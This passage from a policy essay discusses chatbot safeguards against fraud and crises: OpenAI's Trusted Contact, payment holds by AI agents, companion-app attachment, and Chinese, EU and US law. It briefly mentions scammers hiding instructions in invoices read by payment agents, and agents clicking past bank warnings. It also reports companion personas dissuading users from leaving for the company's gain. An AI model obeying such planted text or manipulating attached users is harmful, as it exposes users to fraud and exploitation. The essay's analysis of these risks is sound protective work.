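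This measure requires a record that anyone who picks up the user's phone could read, including a relative who wants to control her. She may also resent finding out that the chatbot remembered. The chatbot could partly address these problems by asking at the end of the first conversation whether she would like a reminder, although a victim who trusts her fiancé may well decline.

AI companies may also have records that identify scam victims, much like the customer databases that American postal inspectors seized from scammers. Scammers use chatbots to write to their victims, so a company that closes a scammer's account may hold messages meant for people who are still paying. If these messages include a name or phone number, the police could use them to warn the victim. False alarms should be less common than when a company guesses from a user's own words that they are being scammed, because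 the evidence comes from the offender.

### Trusted contacts

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that covers only self-harm, not fraud. An adult user can name one other adult, who must accept an invitation within a week. If automated monitoring finds a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact first. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice that includes none of the chat. They aim to decide within an hour. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the feature is available in most countries, but only on personal accounts.

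In some ways this is better than the version in finance. The contact has agreed to the role and gets guidance on handling a difficult conversation, and the user is told that an alert may be sent before it goes out. But a user can name only one person, so the reviewers have nobody else to contact if that person is unsuitable.

OpenAI hasn't published figures on uptake, and a spokesperson reported "good adoption" to NPR without giving a number. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users she asked about the feature. It didn't tell a colleague who set up a new account either, and when she asked about the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of another app. ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when someone seems to be in serious distress while typing, but the feature doesn't yet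 work in voice conversations.

That is late to be choosing a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Fewer than half of American investors say they have a contact, even though their brokers have to ask for one. Some users will refuse for reasons a prompt can't address. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman points out that people seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden on others.

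The closest evidence on errors comes from OpenAI's older system for alerting parents of teenagers, on which it built Trusted Contact. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which 450 prompts triggered two alerts. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. In further tests on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders produced no alerts.

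OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The figures suggest that the system misses many serious conversations, as one would expect if OpenAI had set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They don't give a rate of missed alarms, because a prompt that warrants a helpline number doesn't necessarily warrant a call to a parent.

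If OpenAI extended Trusted Contact to fraud, the contact could be the person exploiting the user, a problem that hardly arises with suicide. OpenAI would need an exception like the one brokers have for contacts they suspect, but its reviewers would know much less about the contact than a broker does.

ChatGPT could extend part of the feature without this risk by suggesting ways to start a conversation about a suspected scam and letting the user choose whom to talk to. If a company does send alerts about fraud, it should probably leave out the chat, as OpenAI does. In the ARC study, older adults rated their comfort with the assistant using their chat history at 5.6 out of 7, and with a relative or other care partner receiving it at 4.8. The situations were imaginary, but answers about care partners varied widely, and that variation is a good reason to let each user decide.

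### Holds and payment agents

A chatbot that can't make payments can delay only its own help, for example by holding a draft until the next day. If it is also an agent, meaning software that takes actions for the user, and has permission to pay people, it could hold a payment too. It would have the amount and the recipient, as a bank does, along with information from the conversation, such as that the recipient is a fiancé the user has never met.

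The rules for brokers would be a sensible starting point. The agent should tell the user immediately that it has held the payment and why, keep paying the usual bills, and release the money after a fixed time unless it has found stronger evidence of fraud. Because the user could still pay through her own banking app, an agent's hold is much weaker than Wang's block on her customer at DBS, but a mistaken hold also does less harm.

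A user could also set a rule in advance, such as requiring the agent to wait 24 hours before paying more than £500 to anyone new. This would work without a detector, and the agent wouldn't have to accuse anyone. It would delay some genuine payments, but only under conditions the user had chosen.

Payment agents could also weaken banks' existing protections. If an agent meets a warning screen and clicks "Continue", the customer never sees the warning or the buttons beside it. If the bank asks what the payment is for, the agent may give a fluent, consistent answer, much like a well-coached victim. Agents should therefore pass warnings and questions to the user and wait for her reply. Scammers may also try to manipulate the agent directly by hiding instructions in an invoice or message that the user asks it to read. A rule about new recipients would help here only if text from outside sources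 couldn't change it.

### When the user is attached to the chatbot

All of this assumes that the company wants the user to get away from whoever is exploiting them. When a user falls in love with the chatbot itself, the company may earn money from the attachment, and almost every measure that would help the user would also reduce their use of the product. Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" invited Thongbue Wongbandue to visit, though no one at Meta wished him harm. The father of an adult Gemini user is suing Google, heise online reports, alleging that the chatbot drew his son into a delusional relationship with an AI persona and contributed to his suicide.

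Companion apps, which sell this kind of relationship, also seem to handle crises worse than general-purpose chatbots. In a study of simulated teenagers, reported in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, they did worse on all five measures, including recognising when to involve a human professional. The study doesn't show whether commercial interest was the reason. They may also run on weaker models, or stay in character when they should drop it.

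The teller's conversation doesn't work if the persona conducts it, because a man whose virtual girlfriend tells him he may be too attached to her is still having an intimate conversation with her. The warning should come from outside the persona, in a different voice and a separate part of the screen. It should also stay visible, unlike the notice that scrolled out of Wongbandue's sight. If the user asks whether the persona is real, the chatbot should drop the character and tell him the truth.

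Unlike other chatbots, a companion app can limit what its users spend because they are paying it. It can cap monthly spending, wait a day before accepting a large purchase, or refund one. It doesn't need a bank's help to do this, and it risks only its own revenue.

Cutting the user off would be cruel and possibly dangerous, because he may grieve for the chatbot as romance-scam victims grieve for the relationship. Many people also find these conversations worthwhile. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, about a third of people had turned to a chatbot because they feared being judged by other people, and about a quarter because they didn't want to burden anyone. Almost four in five were satisfied with the conversation. It would be safer for the chatbot to stay available while gradually encouraging the user to seek other company.

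Governments also take different positions on AI companionship for older people. Pennsylvania's guidance for people who work with older adults, *AI Companions*, warns that the companionship could become dangerous in the long term and that the apps collect a lot of personal data. China's new rules encourage companies to provide companionship for older people, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

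Outsiders could test whether a company puts its own interest ahead of its users'. They could tell its chatbot's persona that they want to cancel the subscription, have a date with someone they met at church, or are going to bed, and record whether it tries to dissuade them. An independent body should run these tests, since the company profits when the persona keeps users from leaving.

### Legal duties and protections

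China's rules on companion services, in force since July 2026, come closest to requiring a trusted contact for fraud. Providers that detect a life-threatening situation must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The firm's examples of such situations include suicidal intent and "major property loss". The rules also ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, and forbid providers from obstructing a user who wants to leave.

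An earlier draft of China's rules on anthropomorphic AI included specific protections for older users. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, it would have required providers to alert the emergency contact to any danger to an older person's life, health or property. The draft also barred services from imitating an older user's relatives. According to Latham & Watkins's summary, the duty to alert in the final version covers users of any age but only more serious dangers, and the ban on virtual relatives protects only minors.

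The Chinese duty has three weaknesses. It begins when the provider detects the danger, so a company could reduce its obligations by looking less carefully. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services, so they probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot that helps with a loan letter. And the fines are small, at most about $15,000, or $30,000 if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

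Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Regulators don't have to prove that the company intended to distort the person's behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

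A companion app that exploited an old man's confusion to sell him expensive upgrades might well break this rule, but a chatbot that merely failed to notice a scam almost certainly wouldn't, because it wouldn't have exploited anyone. The ban therefore mainly protects users who are attached to the chatbot and does little for those whom someone else is deceiving. It may also not cover a recently bereaved man of 45, unless a court treats bereavement or loneliness as a "specific social situation".

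Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues note that current laws don't specify what should happen when the user refuses the referral. A chatbot that gives a crisis line's number once and then drops the subject may therefore comply.

American chatbot companies have less legal protection than banks when they intervene. The immunity in state hold laws covers financial institutions, so a chatbot company that wrongly tells a daughter about her mother's relationship can't rely on it. Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, may not help either, because the chatbot writes its own replies. The user's advance consent is probably a company's best defence, which is another reason to ask for a trusted contact at the start.

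Legislators could extend the banks' immunity to chatbot companies, but it would be safer to protect only alerts to someone the user had named, and only if the company had told the user first. If the immunity covered every alert made in good faith, companies would have little to lose from false alarms, and their users would bear the harm.
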